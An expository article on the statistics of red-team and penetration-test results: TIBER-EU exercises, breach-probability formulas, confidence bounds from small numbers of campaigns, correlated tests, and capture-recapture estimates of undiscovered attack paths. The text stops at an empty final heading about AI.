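# Red-team and penetration test results as statistical evidence of protection

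## What red teams and penetration tests do, and what breach probability means

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined set of computer systems. A red team exercise is an authorized simulated attack on a whole organization, with a stated objective and usually without its defenders' knowledge. Companies, banks and government agencies commission both, and some later cite the outcome as a sign of how well protected they are. In doing so they make a claim about probability, even if they give no number, because they suggest that a real attacker would probably fail too. How well the outcome supports that claim depends on what the testers did and were allowed to do, how often real attackers try, and what means those attackers have.

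### Systems and organizations as targets

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for federal agencies, divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the parties agree on rules and goals without testing any systems. In the discovery phase, the testers scan the network, list its machines and services, and compare them with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the weaknesses they found. Many exploits don't give full control, so testers use each piece of access to look for more weaknesses, moving back and forth between discovery and attack. Most tests are mainly a search for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. A vulnerability scan, as the Center for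 Internet Security (CIS) explains, only checks whether known weaknesses are present and doesn't try to exploit them.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, describes red team exercises as an extension of penetration testing that also covers the organization's ability to defend itself. The attackers may exploit software, or they may target people, for example by sending a false email, making a telephone call or looking over someone's shoulder.

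Secrecy matters as much as scope. In an overt test, the IT staff know about the test and may help, while in a covert test only upper management knows. Overt tests cost less, carry less risk and are more common, but NIST considers covert testing a better indication of everyday security because administrators who don't know about the test are no more alert than usual. Covert tests cover fewer weaknesses, since the testers want to find out what harm an attacker could do and normally get in through the most rudimentary weaknesses available. Their report describes the path they took and may leave out others that were open.

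### The course of one exercise

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks share a procedure called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming) for red team exercises at banks and other financial firms. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets a deadline for nearly every step, which makes it a convenient example.

An exercise begins when the authority sends a bank written notice. The bank appoints a small control team to manage the exercise's risks. According to the ECB's explainer *What is TIBER-EU?*, only this team within the bank knows about the exercise, although under the full framework the board also approves the scope and hears about progress. The exercise tests the detection and response of the blue team, which is everyone else who defends the bank, including staff at its suppliers.

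The control team has up to six months to prepare. It lists the functions whose failure would seriously harm the bank (as a rule of thumb, no more than ten) and the systems that support them. For each system, it sets the testers at least one objective, such as reading confidential data or gaining the ability to change records. The ECB calls each objective a flag. The bank also hires a threat intelligence provider and, in most cases, an outside team of testers.

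The intelligence provider studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, look-alike web domains and indiscreet posts by employees. It then drafts attack scenarios based on groups that might plausibly target the bank, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Adversary emulation means copying the known methods of a particular kind of attacker, as these scenarios do. One scenario may instead use methods that the provider expects to see in future.

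Next the testers spend two to three weeks writing a plan. It contains the rules of engagement, which are the agreed limits on what they may attack, by what means and for how long. Their contract must forbid blackmail, threats and bribery of employees, and attacks on systems outside the scope. The bank must then allow at least 12 weeks for the attack. The testers break in, move from machine to machine towards the systems that matter, and try to reach each objective. They log every action and meet the control team at least once a week.

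Testers sometimes get stuck. Suppose their objective is a file on a payments server, and after a month of phishing emails no employee has let them in. The control team can then give them a leg-up, which is access or information that lets them test the later stages of the attack. In this case, it might be an ordinary employee's laptop and login. Under the ECB's rules, a leg-up should not consist of direct access to the objective, and the control team should not switch off security controls. The testers must record each leg-up.

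If the blue team notices the attack, its members will think it is real. Members of the control team therefore sit at the top of the escalation chain for security incidents, where they can stop a call to the police or another outside body. If detection stops the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue while keeping the test secret. As a last resort, testers and defenders continue openly together, which is called purple teaming. A criminal caught by the defenders cannot restart in this way, so an objective that testers reach after a detection and a restart is weaker evidence of danger than one they reach undetected.

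When the attack phase is over, the control team tells the blue team what has happened. The testers report within four weeks. The blue team compares its own observations with theirs, and both sides replay the attack step by step within ten weeks of its end. The bank then writes a summary and a repair plan. The summary must list the objectives reached and missed, the leg-ups, the detections and the departures from the plan, which are the entries a statistician would ask for. The repair plan includes the root cause of each fault and the people responsible for fixing it. Afterwards, the authority attests that the exercise followed the procedure, not that the bank is secure, and under ECB policy nobody passes or fails.

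### Why organizations commission tests

Most clients commission red teams and penetration tests to find faults, not to produce statistics. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* compares a penetration test to a health check that detects high blood pressure before it does harm. A tester who has read the customer database through an unpatched server has proved that the route exists, and the owner can close it without estimating how likely a criminal was to use it.

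The tests also serve as training, because the replay shows defenders which of their alarms did not go off and why. Some firms also test because the law requires it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria for deciding which financial firms must undergo such tests, and those firms need evidence that a proper test took place.

The remaining purpose is to measure protection. NIST says organizations can use penetration testing to determine a system's "degree of penetration resistance" to adversaries within set limits of time, resources and skill. In its older technical guide, NIST goes further, saying that scanning and penetration techniques can help "predict the likelihood" of a successful attack. Test results used for this purpose do need statistical interpretation, because the owner wants to know about attacks that have not happened.

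An exercise designed for one of these purposes can be poor at another, and leg-ups are the clearest case. They make an exercise more instructive because testers can try the inner defences even when the outer ones hold. But if testers reach the payments server from a laptop that the control team gave them, the result is evidence about the chance of reaching the server from inside, not about the chance of getting inside. Suppose outsiders gain a foothold in one campaign out of ten and go on to reach the objective in half of those cases. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Counting the assisted exercise as a full success would overstate the danger, and counting it as a failure would discard what it revealed about the inner defences.

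The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests federal agencies, local governments and private organizations to find their weaknesses, and publishes yearly success rates for the techniques its testers used. In *Cyber Assessments*, CISA warns against treating these figures as a rigorous statistical representation of the country's varied organizations.

### From success probability to breach probability

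A campaign is one complete attempt by one attacker or test team to reach an objective. Its success probability is the chance that a given kind of attacker, with given resources, reaches that objective, so the number is meaningful only when the attacker is specified. The research organization RAND similarly proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for the weights of AI models (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and defined each level by the attackers it should withstand.

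Breach probability is a different quantity: the chance of at least one successful real attack in a stated period. It depends on success probability and on how often attackers try. Let attackers of type *i* launch λᵢ campaigns a year on average, and let each campaign succeed with probability pᵢ. Successful campaigns of that type then arrive at an average rate of λᵢ × pᵢ a year, and adding up the types gives the expected number of successes from all of them. If campaigns arrive independently and at a steady average rate (what statisticians call a Poisson process), the chance of a year with no success at all is exp(−Σ λᵢpᵢ). The breach probability for the year is the remainder:

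P = 1 − exp(−Σ λᵢpᵢ)

Take an organization with two kinds of enemy. The figures are invented for the arithmetic.

| Attacker | Campaigns a year | Success probability | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A state | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 0.12 |

The breach probability is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11% a year. Two thirds of the expected successes come from the state, although it attacks once in ten years on average. A red team that emulated the criminals perfectly would fail in 98 exercises out of 100, and the organization could truthfully report that skilled testers had failed to get in.

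Such a team could estimate one of the four inputs, the criminals' probability of success. A team could in principle estimate the state's probability of success too, but it would need a state's resources, time to prepare, and the freedom to recruit insiders or go through suppliers. No red team can estimate the attack rates, because testers come when the organization invites them. Estimates of those rates have to come from incident records and intelligence, which are both sparse for rare attackers.

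The missing inputs can affect the breach probability far more than the measured one. If we fix the criminals' success probability at 0.02, as if the tests had established it exactly, and vary the state's attack rate from one campaign in fifty years to three in ten years, the breach probability ranges from about 5% to about 24% a year. Halving the criminals' success probability, which might take a good deal of security work, lowers the original 11% only to about 9.5%.

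Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The criminals' 0.02 could mean that each group has its own 2% chance of getting in, or that there is a 2% chance of a hole that every group would find and a 98% chance that no group can get in. A single test cannot distinguish between these readings. Under the first, the probability that criminals breach the organization in a year is 3.9%. Under the second it is 1.7%, because if one group fails, any other group that year will fail too. The gap widens over many years, since the total probability of a breach keeps rising under the first reading but can never exceed 2% under the second.

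### Three inferences from a test result

Anyone who turns a test outcome into a breach probability has to generalize from one test to the organization, from the test team to real attackers, and from the day of the test to the following year.

A test covers only a small part of what an organization has to defend. Even a full TIBER-EU exercise may consist of only three scenarios, and NIST cautions that testing often has a narrow scope and is not a comprehensive evaluation. Another team, or the same team with a different first guess, might have got further. A few failed campaigns are compatible with a wide range of success probabilities. The upper confidence bound is the highest success probability still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

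Testers are at a disadvantage to real attackers in some ways and at an advantage in others. Real attackers can take as long as they need, as NIST points out, while testers work to a deadline. If an exercise ends at week 12 before the testers reach their objective, the result gives only a minimum for the time they would have needed, which statisticians call a censored result. Law and ethics also limit what testers can do. Skill varies between teams too. Turner, in DIGIT, reports a warning from the UK's cyber agency that testers without experience of industrial systems could overlook weaknesses specific to them. But testers often start with information that an outsider would have to work for. Staff who test their own employer already know what its alarms can detect, which is one reason the ECB restricts the use of internal testers. So the defences can be weaker than they appear when testers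 fail, or stronger than they appear when testers succeed, and the size of either error depends on the attacker being considered.

Test results also go out of date. NIST calls an assessment a "snapshot" and suggests that a penetration test once a year may be enough because of the cost and the risk to live systems. TIBER-EU exercises are normally three years apart. Between tests, the organization installs software and hires people, and attackers learn new methods. If the testers got in, the organization also closes the route they used, so the success probability they demonstrated applies only to the system before the repair. The new probability should be lower, but nobody knows by how much until somebody attacks again.

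## What a small number of successes and failures can show

The simplest way to quantify red team results is to treat each campaign as a trial that succeeds if the testers reach the objective and fails if the organization repels them. Let p be the probability of success for a team with a given skill and amount of time. The organization has to infer p from a few outcomes.

### Runs without a success

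Suppose an organization has repelled n campaigns out of n. If the campaigns are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, because each one fails with probability 1 − p. A high p makes a long run of failures unlikely, so the run is evidence against high values. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p under which the run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

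upper confidence bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They want to stop doctors from calling a treatment harmless after testing it on only a few patients.

| Campaigns, all repelled | Upper bound on success probability (95% confidence) |
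|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

One repelled campaign rules out very little, because even a team that wins 90% of the time loses one campaign in ten. Three repelled campaigns in a row still don't rule out a team that wins 60% of the time. A TIBER-EU exercise needs at least three scenarios, so a bank that holds out in all of them is roughly in this position, though the scenarios may not count as separate campaigns.

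The last three rows of the table come from solving the formula for the number of campaigns. To claim a success probability below some value p₀, the owner must repel at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) campaigns. At the ECB's minimum of 12 weeks per attack, 29 campaigns run one after another would take almost seven years, and 299 would take 69. If one campaign succeeds, the owner needs 46 campaigns instead of 29 to claim a bound of 10%.

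A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. Carter and Woolson give the example of add-on treatments meant to protect patients' hearing during chemotherapy, which permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the new treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. At the same confidence level, an owner would need 22 repelled campaigns to claim that a campaign's probability of success is below 10%.

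For runs longer than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends to medical reviewers. A bound of one in a million would therefore require about three million clean trials. Software engineers faced this problem when they tried to certify life-critical programs, and Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at that level.

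The 95% is a property of the method. For software, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that if the true failure probability were worse than the bound, the program would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. People often take this to mean there is a 95% probability that the true value lies below the bound, which is a different claim and can be badly wrong, as a later example will show.

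### Mixed results

If testers succeed in four campaigns out of five, the observed rate is 80%, but the exact binomial interval at 95% confidence runs from about 28% to 99%. The lower end is the success probability that would produce four or more successes 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the one that would produce four or fewer 2.5% of the time. The five results are therefore compatible with an organization that usually repels such teams and with one that almost never does.

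The textbook shortcut, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does badly here. For four successes in five campaigns, it gives an interval from 45% to 115%. For three repelled campaigns, it gives an interval of zero width at 0%, which implies that no attack could ever succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined the same problem in small tests of language models. They generated 80,000 artificial data sets with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 observations, the shortcut's 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. The exact interval is wider than it needs to be, so they prefer an approximation called the Wilson score interval. For the five campaigns, it gives 38% to 96%, which is narrower than the exact interval but no more useful for showing good protection.

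The interval also depends on what the owner counts as a success. If one of the four successes depended on a leg-up and the owner reclassifies it as a failure, the count becomes three successes in five, with an exact interval of 15% to 95%. An owner who decides this after seeing the results can find a reason to choose the more favorable count.

When testers succeed in all n attempts, the lower confidence bound on their success probability is 0.05^(1/n) (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023, *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*). The bound is about 37% for three successes out of three and 74% for ten out of ten.

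### How far one result shifts the odds

An owner may want to know only whether the organization is strong or weak by the standards of its industry, which is a cruder question than the value of p. Suppose that red teams nearly always succeed, breaching strong organizations in 85% of exercises and weak ones in 98% (invented figures).

A success is then 0.98/0.85 = 1.15 times as likely at a weak organization as at a strong one. This number, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds that the organization is weak. If the odds were even before the exercise, a success raises the probability of weakness from 50% to about 54%. A repelled attack is much more informative. It is 0.15/0.02 = 7.5 times as likely at a strong organization as at a weak one, so it raises the probability of strength from 50% to 88%. Testers would have to succeed about 14 times in a row to shift the odds as far in the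 other direction.

A breach proves that a route into the system exists. Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues, who work on military systems at Lockheed Martin, treat that finding as certain in *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* (2024). But the owner learns almost nothing from it about whether a better-defended organization would have done better.

The factor of 7.5 depends on the assumption that the testers were good. Suppose the team might have been so poor that it would have failed against any organization, and that strong and weak organizations were equally likely to hire such a team.

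| Chance that the testers were poor | Strong organization repels them | Weak organization repels them | Factor in favour of "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 2% | 7.5 |
| 1% | 15.9% | 3.0% | 5.3 |
| 5% | 19.3% | 6.9% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 32.0% | 21.6% | 1.5 |

The factor for a repelled attack falls quickly because a skilled team rarely fails against a weak organization. Even a small chance of poor testers can therefore make them the more likely explanation for a failure. With a 10% chance of poor testers and even odds that the organization is weak, a repelled attack leaves a 57% probability that the testers were poor. The factor for a success stays at 1.15 because poor testers never succeed.

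If weak organizations also tend to hire weak testers, a repelled attack can even be evidence of weak protection. Suppose the testing team is poor 5% of the time at strong organizations and 20% of the time at weak ones. Strong organizations then repel 19.3% of their tests and weak ones 21.6%, so a repelled attack suggests slightly weaker protection than a breach does. An organization that hired the cheapest bidder and cites the clean result may be in this situation.

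An attack can fail because the testers had too little time, just as it can because they had too little skill. Lardieri and colleagues observe that most cyber test teams continue until the money or the schedule runs out, so a repelled attack may reflect a small budget. Medical reviewers have the same problem with drug trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Anyone shown a red team report with no successful attacks could ask the testers similar questions.

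### Dependence between tests

The formula for the upper bound treats the campaigns as independent, but there are good reasons to doubt that they are. A team that comes back for a second campaign brings the same tools and blind spots. Hiring a different team helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one missile-warning program, with instructions not to discuss it, and ran a million random test cases on each. Of these programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases. But different programs failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people who work separately on a hard problem tend to make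 the same mistakes. Red teams that have taken the same courses and read the same manuals may well overlook the same routes.

A standard correction for observations that come in similar groups is the "design effect". *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives it as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations in each group and ICC is the intracluster correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. When the ICC is 1, there is nothing to gain from measuring more than one member of a group, as Littenberg and MacLean (2006) point out in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*.

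Here is what the correction does to ten repelled campaigns by one team:

| Correlation between campaigns | Effective number of campaigns | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

The correction comes from survey work and is only approximate for a run without successes. Choosing the correlation is the larger difficulty. Littenberg and MacLean measured it for 112 characteristics of diabetes patients grouped by medical practice and found a median of 0.0185. The correlation was 0.288 for whether patients had received a certain blood test on time, which depends largely on how the practice operates. Red team results depend heavily on the habits of one team and one set of defenders, so the higher figure is probably the better guide, though this is a guess by analogy.

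Salako and Zhao model dependence between successive tests. Applied to red teaming, their model has two parameters: the probability p that a campaign succeeds, and the probability λ that one success follows another. The campaigns are independent when λ equals p. For an organization that testers breach 30% of the time, the chance of repelling ten campaigns in a row is 3% if they are independent and 31% if λ is 0.8. If λ is 1, the chance is 70%, the same as for a single campaign, because every campaign ends as the first one did. A run of any length then provides no more evidence than its first result, as in the earlier example of a hole that either every criminal group would find or none would.

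A long clean record can even lower confidence. Salako and Zhao consider a cautious assessor who assigns a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated and assumes the worst case the evidence allows. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then declines towards zero, because a very long run becomes easier to explain by easy tests or unnoticed failures than by good software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion analysis, adds that a system with no failures can warrant less confidence than one with a few. For example, a red team that occasionally succeeds has at least shown that it can break in. The paper also finds cases in which assuming independence does almost no harm.

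### Changing systems, uneven testers and missing results

The formula also assumes that p is the same in every campaign, which requires an unchanged system. A bank that faces a TIBER-EU exercise every three years needs six years to collect three results, and its systems will change in that time. If it repels all three attacks, the 63% bound applies to a kind of average of p over three versions of its systems. If the two older versions could not be breached, attacks on the current one could succeed with a probability of up to 95% and the record would still meet the 5% criterion. In this worst case, the latest test alone would give the same bound.

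Tester skill varies in the same way. Pooled results from several teams give the average success probability of the teams the owner happened to hire, but the owner is probably most worried about the best attackers. If half the teams never succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, the pooled rate is 30%, even though no team succeeds at that rate.

Missing results may be the worst problem for an outsider. An organization that testers breach 80% of the time has a 20% chance of repelling any one campaign, but if it commissions five, it has a 67% chance of repelling at least one, and it can publicize only that result. The same thing happens across an industry even if no organization hides a series of tests. If 200 companies each commission one test, testers breach 90% of them, and only the companies that repelled the attack issue a statement, the public will read about 20 repelled attacks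 and no breaches. A reader who doesn't know how many tests took place can't calculate a bound.

### Starting from a prior

The Bayesian alternative starts by expressing what the owner believed before the tests as a probability distribution over p, called the prior. This is usually a beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After s successes and f repelled campaigns, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters a + s and b + f, so a and b act like counts of earlier successes and repelled campaigns. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a = b = 1, which makes every value of p equally likely before the tests.

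This method works with any number of results and gives the direct probability statements that people want. With the uniform prior, three repelled campaigns give a 95% probability that p is below 53%. But with so few results, the answer depends heavily on the prior. For example, one owner might start from the uniform prior, a second might believe that red teams nearly always win (a = 9, b = 1), and a third might believe that this organization is exceptional (a = 1, b = 9).

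| Prior | Mean of p before testing | After 3 repelled campaigns | After 10 | After 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Red teams nearly always win | 90% | 69% | 45% | 23% |
| Exceptional organization | 10% | 8% | 5% | 3% |

After three repelled campaigns, the bound on p is 63% at 95% confidence. For the second owner, the probability that p lies below 63% is only 30%, so it would be a mistake to read the 95% as that probability.

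Two priors with the same mean can give different levels of confidence that a system meets its target. Salako and Zhao compare three beta priors for a nuclear safety system, each with a mean failure probability of one in 10,000. Before any testing, these priors give 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets its target of one in 10,000. An outsider should therefore ask for the prior along with the result. A prior based on how often similar teams have breached similar organizations is easier to defend than one based on the owner's opinion of its defences, though deciding which teams and organizations are similar also takes judgement.

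### Herley's objection

All of this assumes that observation can support a claim of security. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley disputes that for a large class of claims. He argues that breaking into a system shows it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a breach may still happen later. For example, he had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show the password is safe. A prediction that an attacker will guess it one day can never be proved wrong either, because the prediction has no date.

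Herley then distinguishes claims that a safeguard is sufficient from claims that it is necessary. One successful attack refutes a claim of sufficiency. Refuting a claim of necessity would require a system that is secure without the safeguard, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Safeguards therefore accumulate, because new attacks can always justify adding another and no evidence can ever justify removing one.

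Making the milder claim that a safeguard improves security doesn't by itself make the claim testable. If organizations with and without the safeguard fare equally well, its defenders can reply that the main defence never failed, or that attackers found an easier route. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. These conditions must also be precise. He gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition too vague for anyone ever to show that it had been met.

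A bound that specifies the attacker and budget meets much of this objection. One example is the claim that a team of five experienced testers, with 12 weeks and no inside help, has less than a 10% chance of copying a certain file. This is a claim of sufficiency with a time limit and stated conditions, so evidence can count against it. If it were true, two or more successes in three campaigns would happen less than 3% of the time. Three campaigns can therefore discredit the claim, while supporting it would take 29 repelled campaigns. Herley himself considers probabilities very useful in practice once the analyst assumes realistic limits on what attackers know and can afford.

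The philosophical paper *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This fairly describes what happens after a successful red team exercise, when the owner repairs the fault and revises the claim. But a history of refuted and revised claims does not give a success probability for the current one.

The bound doesn't show how closely real attackers resemble the one named in the claim. Herley notes that an organization can meet every goal it has set and still suffer a breach when an attacker does something the model doesn't cover. If someone gets in by bribing an administrator, that doesn't refute the claim about five testers and 12 weeks, because the claim didn't cover bribery. But the owner could use the same reasoning to excuse any breach, by deciding that the intruder must have been more capable than the named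 attacker. The condition would then be as flexible as "sufficiently motivated". To prevent this, the owner has to write down the attacker's skills, time, money and permitted methods before the tests begin, in enough detail that a stranger could judge whether a later intruder fits the description.

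## Counting the ways in that testers did not find

When a test ends, the organization closes the attack paths in the report, and its protection then depends on the paths the testers missed. Nobody has a list of those, but the rate at which testers find attack paths during a test and the overlap between two teams' findings give some idea of how many are left.

### Discovery curves

If testers find many weaknesses in the first week and almost none in the tenth, it is natural to conclude that few remain. Lardieri and colleagues tried to make forecasts from this pattern, using data from a major defence programme. Testers recorded 153 findings in the first week. The weekly count dipped in weeks two and three, surged in weeks four and eight, and then declined. The researchers fitted an exponential curve and a straight line to the first nine weeks and compared both with the findings from later weeks.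 The exponential curve falls by a constant percentage each week and never reaches zero, and they call its estimate conservative. The straight line reached zero in week 23, an estimate they consider accurate.

In a 26-week test, the team made 80% of its findings by week 13 and 90% by week 16. The last 10%, 134 findings, took about ten weeks, while the first 134 took less than one. Lardieri and colleagues estimate that the last 10% cost ten times as much as the first 10%, and they recommend agreeing in advance to stop testing at a predicted 90% of findings.

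This is a sensible way to decide when to stop paying testers, but it is weak evidence of protection. The 90% is a share of what this team eventually found, and nobody knows what share of the existing weaknesses the team found. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Suppose weekly findings have fallen from 100 to 50 over nine weeks. A straight line through those two points reaches zero after nine more weeks and predicts 225 more findings, while an exponential curve through them predicts about 650.

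The weekly count also depends on how much the testers worked. On a smaller programme, only part of the team was at work in the second week, and findings peaked in the third, when the team worked on nothing else. In the sixth week the whole team concentrated on the system again but found less. That drop is better evidence that fewer ways in remained than a drop in a week with little testing would be, so the curve should plot findings against hours of work. Lardieri and colleagues concede that small programmes produce too little data to fit a curve. A red team exercise with three scenarios is likely to produce even less.

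Finally, a trivial misconfiguration and a route to the payments server each count as one finding on the curve. According to the same paper, test teams regularly find critical risks late in a programme, so a team that stops at 90% may miss some of the worst.

### The claim of 100% power

Lardieri and colleagues also say that exploratory testing, which includes penetration testing, has a statistical power of "100%", because a weakness that testers have exploited is certainly real. But power normally means the probability that a test detects something that exists. A successful intrusion rules out a false alarm, which is a different kind of error. If 20 paths lead to a file and testers find 12 of them, there are no false alarms, but the testers have missed eight paths, so their power is 60%.

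The 100% comes from starting with attack paths that somebody has already recognized and asking whether each is a real risk. The calculation leaves out paths that nobody has recognized. Even a recognized path may still be open when testers fail to get through it.

An owner can measure testers' power by planting weaknesses and counting how many the testers find, an approach that *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes for software. If the testers find six of ten planted weaknesses, the owner can estimate their power at about 60%, although ten is a small sample and the estimate applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones.

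### Two teams on the same system

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, tag them, release them and later take a second catch. If a third of the second catch carries tags, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the formula for this method, called capture-recapture, and notes that others have applied it to software faults. If the first sample contains n₁ items, the second n₂, and both contain the same n₁₂, the estimated total is:

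N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose two red teams test one organization independently. The first finds 12 attack paths and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's paths, so its 10 paths are probably about a third of all the paths. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together the teams found 18 different paths, which leaves about 12 unseen.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is usually the smallest number in the formula:

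| Paths found by both teams | Different paths found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate at all.

The formula also assumes that all attack paths are equally easy to find, which they rarely are. If the four shared paths were so obvious that any team would find them, they would be no evidence of how many harder paths exist. The teams found eight and six of those harder paths, with none in common. Even if there were 100 hard paths, two such teams would have a 60% chance of finding none in common. The true total could therefore be above 100, and the formula would still give 30. Easy paths increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so the organization looks better protected than it is.

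The estimate can also be too high. If one team specializes in deceiving employees and the other in attacking web servers, they will share few findings even if together they have found nearly every way in. Teams that differ only in overall ability distort the estimate less, because the formula doesn't require them to find the same number.

Statisticians have developed versions for these cases. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether bugs differ in how easy they are to detect and whether testers differ in ability. Its worked example allows for both differences. Six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch, and the model predicted a total of 24. A large number of bugs found only once suggests that many others have not been found.

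*STADS* (2018) uses the same idea to estimate the chance that a fuzzer's next test will discover something new. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software enormous numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. The estimate is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If a red team broke in 40 times and used eight of its paths only once, the chance that its next break-in would use a new path is about 8/40, or 20%. Red teams seldom collect such data, because they have little reason to break in again by a path they have already proved.

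Capture-recapture also requires the second team to face the same system as the first, so the owner has to leave the first team's findings unrepaired until the second has finished. A bank may reasonably refuse to leave a route to its payments server open that long. The two teams must also agree on what counts as one path. Otherwise, if the same phishing email deceives two employees, one team may record one path and the other may record two.

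Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, rejects attempts to count undiscovered vulnerabilities. He starts from Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory which implies that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about a program's behavior. No general procedure can therefore list all of a program's vulnerabilities, and Spring finds no reason to believe that their number is limited in practice. He adds that a vulnerability is a violation of a security policy, and policies differ between organizations and change over time.

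The theorem does not prove that any particular system has an unlimited number of usable attack paths. Even if a system did, an attacker with 12 weeks might find none of them. The owner needs to know the chance that someone will find a path in the time available, and that chance can be small however many paths exist.

### Whether attackers find what testers find

Closing a path helps only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. The nearest evidence comes from research on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws for which the vendor has not yet released a fix.

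In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed a private collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws and the attack code written for them, spanning 2002 to 2016. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws over 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over all 14 years. A flaw remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter became public within 18 months.

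In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of 2,679 mostly serious flaws. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was only 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 records. Those records also omit the duplicate discovery of the Heartbleed flaw, which two groups found within days of each other but OpenSSL credited to only one.

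The studies measured different things. RAND compared a private collection of flaws, probably chosen for use in attacks, with flaws that later became public. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to vendors. They probably missed many rediscoveries, because hardly anyone reports a flaw again after the vendor has published a repair. The first version of their paper also wrongly included some duplicates that came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. Removing them lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

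Neither rate measures how often two secret attackers hold the same flaw. Jason Healey of Columbia University made this criticism of the RAND study in The Intercept (2017). Ablon (2017), in a talk with the same title as the study, agreed that comparing several private collections would be ideal.

The rates are also averages across flaws that are easy and hard to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two grades. If severe flaws are also the hardest to find, two teams can find many of the same minor flaws and still miss the severe ones.

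Red teams can also get in without zero-days, by using stolen passwords, badly configured servers and published flaws that the owner has not fixed. Attackers can read the same published lists, so the overlap for such paths is probably well above these rates, but neither study measured it.

### How AI changes the overlap

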